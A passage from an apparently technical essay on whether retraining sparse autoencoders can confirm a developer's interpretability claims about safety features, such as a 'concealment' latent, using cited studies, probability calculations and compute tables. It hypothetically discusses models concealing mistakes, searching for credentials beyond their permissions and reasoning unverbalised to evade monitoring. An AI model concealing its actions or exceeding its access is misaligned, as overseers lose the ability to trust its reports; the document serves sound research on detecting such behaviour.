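The tests themselves may be at fault. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the quality scores in SAEBench are noisier and separate SAEs less well than researchers assume, and recommended dropping two of the scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama 3 8B. It explained none of the variance and scored 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that layer, the editing score hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a useless one. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and don't conclude that SAEs have failed.

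Random dictionaries do well on probing partly because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A label search produces false hits for the same reason.

Retraining with a different seed would immediately reveal that a decoder was frozen. Among 73,728 uniformly random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of only about 0.1. Two dictionaries with frozen decoders and different seeds would therefore share almost no directions, despite their respectable probing scores. With soft-frozen decoders, two directions that start perpendicular could end up just 16 degrees apart, but this would be very unlikely unless training on the activations moved both toward the same direction. So a match with an independent dictionary rules out a kind of luck that good benchmark scores do not.

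### Errors that come back with the same loss

A match does less to rule out errors caused by the training loss, because a second SAE trained with the same loss may repeat them. The clearest evidence of this comes from crosscoders, an SAE variant that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for comparing two models.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, such as a base model and its chat version. Each latent has a single activation value but two decoder directions, one per model. In some latents, the base model's direction shrinks to almost zero length. Researchers had taken these "chat-only" latents to represent concepts that chat training introduced, which is the kind of claim a developer might make about a safety feature.

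Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can create such latents by itself. For a latent with activation f, the penalty is proportional to

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base model still represents it. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents without increasing the penalty. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1 and an activation of 3. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared latent, and 3 + 3 = 6 for a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that each have an activation of 3. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active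 latents instead, so it favours one latent over two.

Minder and colleagues tested each chat-only latent by finding the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then dividing this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They counted a latent as falsely model-specific if the ratio was above 0.6. Besides chat models, they tested a medical model and a reasoning model against the versions they came from:

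| Later model | Latents unique to it, with penalty | Share false | Latents unique to it, BatchTopK | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

This was not visible in overall performance. When Minder and colleagues substituted all of each crosscoder's latents on Gemma, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions. The difference appeared only when they tested subsets of the latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidate latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the crosscoder with the penalty, the latents that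 looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest.

Retraining with the same penalty would probably not have revealed the mistake. Kissane and colleagues had independently trained a crosscoder with that penalty on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, using less than a quarter as many latents and no chat formatting. Minder and colleagues found the same two problems in it, although some of its 265 chat-only latents seemed specific to the chat model. They compared the overall pattern rather than individual latents, so this is evidence that the type of error recurs, not that every false latent does. Still, a reviewer with that second crosscoder could easily have reported that chat-only latents replicate.

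Changing the loss exposed the error, which changing the seed, width or team might not have done. A latent that appears in both a ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty and a TopK SAE is unlikely to be a product of either loss alone. It could still result from a bias that both losses share, such as the tendency of sparse codes to use one composite latent instead of two simple ones.

### Do "reasoning" latents respond to reasoning?

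Researchers check a label by trying to make the latent fire when the concept is absent, or not fire when it is present. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for reasoning, using SAEs that other groups had trained on six models. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 latents that best separated worked solutions from ordinary web text. Earlier papers had used similar contrasts to find "reasoning features", but Ma and colleagues chose their own candidates rather than retesting published labels.

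For each latent, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into web text. A latent for reasoning shouldn't activate much on a stray "wait" or "therefore", but the insertions activated between 45% and 90% of the latents in each combination. That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses whichever insertion method worked best for each latent. Counting only effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range is 23% to 66% in the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail.

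Gemini 3 Pro tested 248 latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each latent, it proposed a description of what the latent detected, then wrote text that fitted the description but contained no reasoning. A text counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's maximum on real reasoning. Many latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

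Gemini also rewrote the passages that activated each latent most strongly, keeping the argument but changing the wording. A paraphrase counted against the label if the latent's activation on it fell below a twentieth of the maximum. None of the 248 latents passed both this test and the counterexample test.

Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B by adding the directions of three top-ranked latents while it answered hard questions. Two of the latents lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 26.7% to 20% and 10%, and the third didn't change it. All three lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions. This is weak evidence against labeling them as reasoning latents, since steering at twice a latent's maximum activation might harm the model even if the latent did represent reasoning.

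The counterexample and paraphrase tests are demanding, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find failures. No latent passed, so the results don't show that a latent that does track reasoning could pass. Worked solutions and web text also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the original contrast could easily select latents that track style. The study gives good reason to distrust labels that rest on a contrast alone, but it doesn't show that no latent tracks reasoning. Its failure rates also don't carry over to deception or concealment, which Ma and colleagues did not test.

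They also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might capture surface cues more readily than reasoning, which suggests that retraining would not help. Suppose an activation has two parts, each of length 1. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", that always points in the same direction. The other represents the reasoning, which varies from case to case and spreads over 100 perpendicular directions. Even if the dictionary contains all 101 directions, the best code under a sparsity penalty shortens each component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning components have a typical size of only 0.1, so the penalty removes nearly all of them.

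For a varying part of size b spread over n directions, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here u = 2, so at most about 5% survives, compared with 64% for the cue. They prove a similar result for TopK, so switching between these two types of SAE may not remove the bias. The argument assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how SAEs train, but it shows how two independent SAEs could agree closely on a "wait" latent that both the developer and the reviewer mistakenly call reasoning.

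Some labels do better under testing. Minder and colleagues tested two of their own chat-specific latents for refusal. One responded strongly to a question about building a bomb and not at all to a hostile remark about French people, while the other did the reverse. The label "things the model refuses" would therefore be too broad for both. Steering supported the narrower labels. When a user asked how to make cheese, steering with the first latent made the model object that the process was complex and needed safety precautions, and steering with the second made it warn about stereotypes. The model still went on to answer both times. These results could have contradicted the narrower labels but did not, although they come from only a few prompts.

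A reviewer could test a concealment latent in the same way. They could insert "secretly" into a recipe to see whether the latent fires on trigger words, and use a transcript in which the model openly apologises for a mistake to see whether it fires on a guilty tone. For a paraphrase, they could take a transcript in which the model omits something and rewrite it in a flat, confident style. If the developer's and reviewer's latents both fire on the apology but not on the flat version, the match has confirmed the direction, but the label "concealment" is wrong.

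### What a match adds to each kind of claim

How much a match confirms depends on which of the five kinds of claim the developer made. Claims about activity have two rows in the table because it is harder to confirm that a feature is inactive than that it is active.

| Developer's claim | Support from a match | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| A direction exists | Strong, if the two runs share little | A null baseline and a dictionary with a different loss |
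| The label is right | Very weak | Trigger words, counterexamples and paraphrases |
| The feature was active | Moderate, if both latents fire at the same points in the transcripts | The same latents on similar but harmless transcripts |
| The feature was inactive | Weak | Known cases of the behaviour, to see whether the latents can detect it |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour | Weak | The same intervention with the reviewer's direction and with control directions |
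| No such feature exists | None | A search that has proved able to find comparable features |

To confirm a claim that the feature was active, the reviewer needs to run their own latent on the developer's transcripts, because latents that agree on ordinary text such as web pages may disagree on an agent's attempts to get around a restriction. If the two latents also agree on the transcripts, the reviewer has confirmed only that the same direction was active. Interpreting that activity as a sign of concealment still depends on the label.

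Agreement that a feature was inactive is weaker evidence, because both SAEs could miss the feature in the same cases. Absorption, for example, could keep both concealment latents from firing in those cases. The reviewer can check for this with a method that doesn't use a sparse dictionary, such as a contrastive vector.

Testing a causal claim requires a new intervention, and even when the directions match, the reviewer's intervention may differ from the developer's. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, about half of the reviewer's direction, by squared length, is perpendicular to the developer's. The reviewer can steer with that perpendicular part alone as a control. If the control has little effect and the full direction reproduces the developer's result, the shared part is probably responsible.

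A match can refute a claim that no feature of a given kind exists, but it can't support one. Suppose a developer finds no latent for awareness of a grader and concludes that the model has no such feature. If two of the reviewer's dictionaries contain matching latents that pass tests of that label, the developer's conclusion is very likely false.

### If there is no unique set of features

Most safety claims don't require a model to have a unique set of features, so a well-tested match can support them even if a different dictionary could divide up the same activations in another way. A monitor, for example, is useful if it reliably fires when the model misbehaves and rarely at other times. Suppose SAEs with different seeds, training text and losses all yield a direction that fires while a model searches for credentials it shouldn't have, and that subtracting any of these directions reduces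 the search more than subtracting control directions does. This would be a fact about the model's behaviour even if other dictionaries contained different features.

A harder objection is that a causal effect may be too easy to produce to be strong evidence, if dictionaries of nearly random directions, such as the frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, can edit facts about as well as trained ones. Their editing test, however, uses a learned selection of latents to swap, and a large random dictionary can approximate many directions by combining latents. This is much less of a problem for a claim about one latent, because a single random direction is almost perpendicular to whichever direction matters. Controls are still necessary, because Anthropic found that steering with unrelated vectors also changed Opus 4.8's behaviour.

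A reproducible direction with a replicated causal effect is useful evidence even if no dictionary is uniquely correct. It justifies using that direction to monitor for the behaviour the reviewer tested, but not concluding that the model is safe when the direction is inactive.

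## What does failing to find the feature show?

Suppose the reviewer trains three dictionaries from different seeds, and none of them contains a match for the developer's concealment latent. The latent may be an accident of the developer's training run, or it may reflect something in the model that all three dictionaries missed. How much the misses count against the claim depends on how often all three dictionaries would miss a real latent, and the average reappearance probability is a poor guide to that.

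### Three misses in a row

On GPT-2, the average latent had a reappearance probability of about 0.75. If every latent had exactly that probability, three independent runs would all miss a real one with probability

0.25³ ≈ 0.016

The reviewer also needs the probability of three misses if the claim is false. Suppose that 2% of new dictionaries would then contain a match by chance. All three dictionaries would miss the feature with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94. The likelihood ratio against the claim is 0.94/0.016, or about 60. A reviewer who was 80% confident in the claim, at odds of 4 to 1, would divide those odds by 60 and end up about 6% confident.

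But latents on GPT-2 did not share one probability. A rough mixture, with illustrative probabilities chosen to keep the average at 0.75, gives a different answer:

| Kind of latent | Share | Reappearance probability | Chance of three misses | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 52% | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 0.000 |
| In between | 38% | 0.63 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Unstable | 10% | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.094 |

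The last column adds up to about 0.11, so the likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.11, or about 8. That is roughly a seventh of the ratio from the simple calculation, and it lowers the reviewer's confidence from 80% to about 33%.

Training more dictionaries barely changes this:

| Misses in a row | Likelihood ratio, one probability for all | Likelihood ratio, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 60 | 8.3 |
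| 5 | 930 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 860,000 | 10.0 |

If the claim is true, three misses make it 83% likely that the latent is of the unstable kind. In this mixture, an unstable latent is missed exactly as often as an accident, so further misses don't help distinguish the two. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 10, which is 1 divided by the unstable share. After ten misses, the reviewer would still be 29% confident in the claim.

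That limit varies widely between models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.5% of latents were unstable in dictionaries with 16,384 latents at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, which would raise the limit to 200. In dictionaries with 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 47% were unstable. The limit there would be about 2, so failing to find the feature could not seriously weaken the claim, however many new seeds were tried.

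All this assumes that an unstable latent can reflect something in the model. If unstable latents were all accidents, a real latent would have to belong to one of the other two groups, and three misses would have a likelihood ratio of about 44. The evidence is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from the least reproducible latents of many runs and trained them briefly. These SAEs reconstructed worse than one trained for equally long from random weights, which suggests that many unstable latents are of little use. But their synthetic experiment showed that real features can produce unstable latents when they share a plane. For the GPT-2 mixture, the right ratio for three misses is therefore between 8 and 44.

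The developer's label may also change these numbers. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents by their explanations with 88% accuracy, and "concealment" sounds more like a stable latent's label. If the same accuracy held here, and in-between latents were equally likely to have either kind of label, the unstable share would fall from 10% to about 2% and the limit would rise to about 55. A miss would then be stronger evidence against the developer's claim. But nobody has tested whether labels for safety concepts predict stability, and such concepts may also be rare in the training text, which would make a miss more likely.

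### Misses with a common cause

The calculation treats the three dictionaries as independent, but the reviewer normally trains them all with one recipe. If that recipe can't learn the feature, all three will miss it. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this. If the claim is true, the probability of three misses then rises from 0.11 to 0.38, and the likelihood ratio falls to 2.5. Three misses then lower the reviewer's confidence in the claim only from 80% to about 62%.

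A recipe can fail in several ways:

- The dictionary may be too narrow to have a latent for the concept.
- It may have had too little training. As Ghosh and colleagues found, reconstruction looks good long before the latents settle.
- The developer's latent may have split, so that several narrower latents cover it and none is close enough to match.
- The concept may be rare in the reviewer's text, even if it is common in the transcripts behind the developer's claim.

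Training an SAE on more data does not always help it find a missing feature. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained SAEs on synthetic 47-dimensional activations with 100 true features, ten active at a time. They also tried a classical algorithm that alternates between finding the best code for each activation and updating the dictionary. With 1,000 samples, the classical algorithm's score for recovering the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98, but the SAEs did not match it however many samples they had. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an optimiser didn't help either, because the decoder directions were wrong.

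This differs from Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiment, in which an optimiser greatly improved the codes. Their SAE had learned nearly perfect directions, so the errors came only from its encoder. A reviewer can fix a miss by changing how they compute activations if their dictionary has the right directions. Otherwise, they have to train the dictionary differently.

The reviewer can also miss a latent that is in the dictionary by measuring it over the wrong part of a conversation. *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, applied a public SAE to a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. After correcting for the number of latents tested, it found 43 that distinguished responses that concealed something from responses that confessed. The result held up on independently released datasets when activations were measured over the assistant's response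 alone, but disappeared when they were pooled over the whole conversation. Some of the latents also reflected language patterns already present in the base model, so even this successful search did not isolate concealment.

### How much can a good reconstruction leave out?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary that explains most of the variance can still miss many features. They used synthetic activations with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in 100, roughly like the long tail in real models. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, neither of which a reviewer would know for a real model.

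All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. They found almost only the most frequent features, because those contribute most to the reconstruction.

Dictionaries can also miss features for reasons other than rarity. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8, even though explained variance was still about 67%. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. They suggest that TopK's hard limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

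Features may be easier to recover from real models than from Korznikov and colleagues' data. According to the classical theory that Barin-Pacela and colleagues review, recovering k active features out of m takes on the order of k × ln(m/k) dimensions. For Korznikov and colleagues' data, that is 20 × ln(160), or about 100, so the activations had barely enough dimensions. With 100 features active out of a million, the formula gives about 920, and a large model may have 4,096. But TopK's near-perfect score on the equal-frequency data shows that having too few dimensions can't fully explain why the other types of dictionary failed.

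The ranking of SAE types may not carry over to other data. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best on *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated and hierarchical. On the same benchmark, matching pursuit SAEs improved their reconstruction by fitting the interference between features instead of learning the features, so an SAE can reconstruct well without having good latents.

These recovery rates describe a randomly chosen true feature, but the developer's SAE has already learned the feature in the claim, so the rates don't directly give the chance of a failed match. If both SAEs mostly learn the most common features, the chance that the reviewer's SAE contains the claimed one is much higher than 8%. A failed match is more likely if the developer used a better recipe than the reviewer. In Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, a developer with a TopK SAE would have found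 43% of the features, and a reviewer with a JumpReLU SAE could have found at most about a fifth of those, even though the two SAEs reconstructed the data equally well.

### Testing the developer's vector directly

The reviewer can avoid most of this uncertainty if the developer shares the latent's decoder direction, encoder vector and threshold. The reviewer can then test the latent on the model without rediscovering it.

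To check whether the developer's latent fires on fresh examples, the reviewer runs it on new transcripts with and without concealment, matched in topic and tone. If the latent doesn't separate the two groups, the label is wrong, regardless of what any other dictionary contains. The reviewer needs the latent's encoder vector and threshold to run this test.

**Does steering or ablation reproduce the effect?** A latent can fire on a concept without causing the behaviour its label suggests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle. If the concealment latent fires reliably but steering with it doesn't change how much the model conceals, that is evidence against the developer's causal claim, though the latent could still be useful as a monitor.

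Steering experiments need more than one random direction as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the outcome under study by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 points at twice the strength. The targeted direction still had a much larger effect at the lower strength, raising the rate by 24 points relative to the random direction and lowering it by 18 points when reversed.

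*Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the typical peak strength of real latents. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions had no distinct effect on the model's responses, compared with 21% to 26% of real latents. So at least 15% of random directions produced a consistent effect. Some models are also easier to disturb than others. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random directions noticeably pushed some larger Qwen models from Chinese towards English.

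The choice of control matters as well as the number. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared contrastive vectors with three kinds:

- random directions of the same length;
- vectors computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled;
- directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

The real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while the average shifts from all three controls were close to zero. The third control is the most useful for a safety claim because it tests whether steering works merely by disturbing the model. But each comparison used only 20 control directions. A vector no better than the controls would still beat all 20 about one time in 21, so a reviewer who wants strong evidence about a single latent needs more control directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used 50 random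 directions at one of its strengths.

**Does adding it to the reviewer's dictionary reduce the error?** Leask and colleagues' stitching method uses this test to find latents with new information. Let e be the reviewer's reconstruction error on one token, h the activation of the developer's latent, and d its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Adding the latent changes the squared error to

‖e − hd‖² = ‖e‖² − 2h(e·d) + h²

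The error falls only if e·d is greater than h/2, which means more than half of the latent's contribution was missing from the reconstruction. Suppose h is 4. If e·d is 3, adding the latent lowers the squared error by 8. If e·d is 1, adding it raises the squared error by 8, because the reviewer's other latents already supplied most of its contribution.

Minder and colleagues' Latent Scaling turns this into a number for many tokens at once. Applied to the reviewer's errors, the best multiple of the latent is

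β = Σ h(e·d) / Σ h²

A β near 1 means the reviewer's dictionary lacks all of the latent's contribution. Minder and colleagues also calculate this multiple for the reconstruction, to distinguish a concept that the dictionary dropped from one that other latents cover. If a reviewer fails to find the feature, a low value on the error and a high value on the reconstruction would suggest that the latent has split.

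This test is more useful for explaining why the reviewer's SAE missed the feature than for supporting the developer's claim. The developer's SAE learned the latent because the latent reduced reconstruction error, so even a latent with an arbitrary direction may reduce the reviewer's reconstruction error too.

**Can a probe find the concept?** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. Unlike an SAE, it looks for one chosen concept and can use the whole activation, so it tests whether the activations contain information about that concept at all.

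In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that were not in the training examples. A probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the full-activation probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe that saw only the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

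Researchers disagree about what such a gap means. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the SAE is working properly. Alternatively, the model may have a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, thinks a large gap shows that the SAE did not find the right concept, for one of these two reasons. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better classifier than an ordinary probe.

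Marks's objection is convincing as a defence of SAEs, since a concept that people find natural need not be a single feature in the model. But it doesn't defend a developer's claim that one particular latent stands for concealment. If a probe detects concealment on new transcripts and the developer's latent does not, the information is present in the model's activations and the developer has identified the wrong latent.

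A failed probe counts against the claim but doesn't disprove it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a model can represent a concept as a direction even when a linear probe can't read it accurately, because other active features interfere. With 100 of a million features active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A probe can also do well on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones. The reviewer should therefore test the probe on kinds of concealment that weren't in its training examples, but shouldn't treat a failure there as proof that the feature is absent.

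### Partial matches in a shared region

The reviewer's dictionaries may still cover the region containing a latent that failed to reappear, but this is weak evidence for the developer's claim. In GPT-2 dictionaries, the region that unstable latents share is so large that a random vector would also lie mostly inside it. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions holds, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length, and with GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the share for most random vectors is between 55% and 65%.

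Reporting the same result as a cosine makes it look better than it is. A random vector with 0.6 of its squared length in a subspace has a cosine of √0.6, or about 0.77, with the nearest direction in that subspace. This is above the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match between two latents. If the developer relies on a shared region, the latent should lie inside it clearly more than control directions do, and the controls should have the same overall shape as the real activations.

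### When the developer says a feature is absent

So far, failing to find the feature has counted against the developer's claim. If the developer instead claims that the model has *no* feature for concealment, failing to find one is consistent with the claim, and the reviewer needs to know how much support it adds.

Claims that a feature is absent are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on misalignment that the model doesn't verbalise. When a model's text reveals less, a developer may want to rely more on a search of its activations that found nothing.

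Failing to find the feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless the dictionary would probably have contained it. Korznikov and colleagues' recovery rates apply directly here, because nobody has found the feature yet. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for 8% of the model's true features, and the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the model does or doesn't have a concealment feature. The probability of finding nothing is 0.92 if the feature exists and about 1 if it doesn't, so an empty search lowers the reviewer's belief that the feature exists from 50% to 48%. With TopK's recovery rate of 43%, that belief would fall to 36%.

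Even these figures overstate the search's value if concealment is rare, because the SAEs recovered almost none of the rare features. Repeating the search with another seed adds even less evidence, since the second dictionary will tend to miss the same rare features. The reviewer learns much more from a search with a known success rate. If the same procedure finds 80% of comparable features known to exist, finding nothing lowers the reviewer's belief that the feature exists from 50% to about 17%.

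A successful search is much stronger evidence than a failed one. A single latent is enough to refute the developer's claim if it fires on concealment in fresh transcripts, does not fire on matched controls, and still fires on concealment when the wording changes. This holds even if the developer's dictionary or others lack that latent, because dictionaries often miss features.

The reviewer may not need a dictionary. Minder and colleagues measured supposedly missing directions in a base model's activations and refuted many claims that the model lacked a concept. A probe can do the same when no latent fits. For example, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a probe predicted one kind of error with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single latent passed the validation tests for it.

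What a dictionary leaves out can also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues divided the difference between Gemma's base and chat models into the part that their crosscoders reconstructed and the part that they missed. Over full responses, substituting the chat model's missed part brought the output slightly closer to the chat model's than substituting the reconstructed part did. Over the first few tokens, however, the reconstructed part did more than twice as well. A developer can therefore accurately report that its dictionary has no latent for concealment while the model conceals things by means that the dictionary doesn't represent. When Anthropic failed to find a latent for awareness of a grader in Mythos Preview, it treated the failure as a possible limitation of its SAEs.

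## How should a reviewer set up the test?

A retraining test can fail before anyone trains a dictionary if the reviewer lacks the access that the claim requires or waits until after seeing the results to decide what counts as a match.

### What the reviewer needs from the developer

A reviewer who has only a label can't test it. They can only ask the developer to word the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. An outside reader of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview is in nearly this position.

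Example texts with the latent's value at each token are more useful, especially if the reviewer chooses the texts. If the developer supplies its strongest examples, the reviewer can check whether a few words account for most of the activity, but not where the latent fires wrongly or fails to fire. A reviewer who writes the texts and has the developer return the values can try counterexamples and paraphrases without access to the model, but still has to trust that the developer reports the values accurately.

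With the latent's decoder vector and exact layer, the reviewer knows which direction to test. These details are of little use on their own, because the reviewer can't see when the latent fires. They become useful when the reviewer can also run the model and record its activations, and so train new dictionaries and fit probes. To test a causal claim, the reviewer also needs permission to change the activations while the model runs.

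| What the reviewer has | What they can test |
|---|---|
| Label | Nothing about the latent itself |
| Texts with activation values | The label and the reported activity, if the reviewer chose the texts |
| Decoder vector and layer as well | How close the direction is to other known vectors |
| Recorded activations as well | Whether the direction reappears, what it responds to, and whether a search could have missed it |
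| Permission to change activations as well | Whether the direction affects behaviour |

The developer should also hand over the latent's encoder vector and threshold, which the reviewer needs to run the original latent on new text. If the developer won't release activations, it could train the new dictionaries itself, with seeds and text the reviewer picks. But the reviewer would then depend on the developer's code, and any error in that code could appear in both the original and new dictionaries.

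A reviewer who already has the vector could adjust the training recipe until something matches, and a developer who hasn't disclosed it could switch to a different latent that happens to match. To prevent both, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the vector before the reviewer starts training, then reveal the vector once training is finished. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

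### How much computing the test takes

Training a dictionary for a small model takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, using 500 million tokens and up to 131,072 latents. Chanin reports about 12 hours on a newer H100 for 1.5 billion tokens, and about 3 hours for 300 million. Two other papers describe very different setups. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 SAEs on each of three models, using two A800 GPUs. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained SAEs with 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, on 80 GB of text.

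| Source | Model | Training text | GPU-hours per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma 2 2B | 500 million tokens | about 1 |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma 2 9B | 500 million tokens | about 4 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | 500 million tokens | about 12 |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen3-1.7B | 80 GB | 116 |
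| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80 GB | 352 |

The figures in the top two rows assume that both GPUs ran throughout. In the last two rows, the slightly smaller model took three times as long on the same text, which shows how much the software and hardware set-up can matter. The low figures at the top probably reflect narrower dictionaries, and training several SAEs on one pass through the language model would also save time. A reviewer who needs several seeds can train them all on one pass too, or can store the activations, which takes about 4 terabytes for 500 million tokens with 4,096 dimensions at two bytes per number.

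The largest model in the table has 9 billion parameters, so a reviewer of a frontier model has to extrapolate. The computation per token is proportional to the number of dimensions times the number of latents. A dictionary with four times the dimensions, eight times the latents and ten times the training text of the Llama dictionary would therefore take 4 × 8 × 10 = 320 times as much computation. If time grew at the same rate, each dictionary would take about 3,800 A100-hours, plus the extra time needed to collect activations from a larger model. Half a dozen such dictionaries would be a serious expense for a small outside group, though not for a developer.

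To check a single claim, a reviewer only needs the cosine between the target vector and each latent in the new dictionary, which takes seconds to compute. A full one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries takes much longer. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core CPU to pair dictionaries with 65,536 latents each, and the time grows with the cube of the width, so dictionaries twice as wide would take about eight times as long.

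Evaluation can take more compute than training. Chanin's language-model SAEs took about 84 H100-hours to train and another 500 to 650 to benchmark, because Chanin tested many snapshots of each. A reviewer can avoid most of the benchmarking by testing only finished dictionaries, and only on the developer's claim.

A reviewer needs to measure consistency because the review is a test of repeatability. Song and colleagues suggest that a one-off study on a fixed type of SAE may do better to spend its budget on longer training instead, but that advice doesn't suit a reviewer.

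### Recipes that make dictionaries agree

Several training methods increase agreement between runs, which could make a failed match more informative, but some are riskier for this test than others.

**Weight regularisation** adds a charge for large weights to the SAE's loss:

loss = reconstruction error + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

E holds the encoder vectors and D the decoder directions. If the decoder directions have a fixed length, as in Jedryszek and Crook's language-model experiments, only the encoder part has an effect. In those experiments, agreement between seeds rose sharply, but most latents died. Steering also seemed to improve, as the share of successful attempts rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. That comparison leaves out latents for which the automatic labeller produced no valid explanation, 115 of the 300 in the regularised SAE and none in the other. Counting them as failures would lower the 13.0%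 to 8.0%, leaving a much smaller gain.

**Archetypal SAEs** require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, the averages are over cluster centres:

D = WC

Each row of C is the centre of one cluster of activations, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance away from the weighted average of these centres. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) tested the relaxed version on DINOv2, a vision model. The mean cosine between matched latents from different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and the explained variance was almost the same. But on language-model activations, Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs, and Choi and colleagues couldn't get results stable enough to include in their comparison.

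**Ordered SAEs** extend the Matryoshka idea by giving every latent its own rank. During training, the SAE must reconstruct the activation from only its first ℓ latents, for many values of ℓ, so the most useful features have to come first. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. On synthetic data with 100 true features, the ordered SAE recovered the features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, against 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE, and agreement between seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the leading latents were more repeatable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the dictionary as a whole was less repeatable. A concealment latent that contributes little to average reconstruction would probably rank low, where the method does worst.

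**Sparse coding** replaces the encoder with a small optimisation problem for each activation x:

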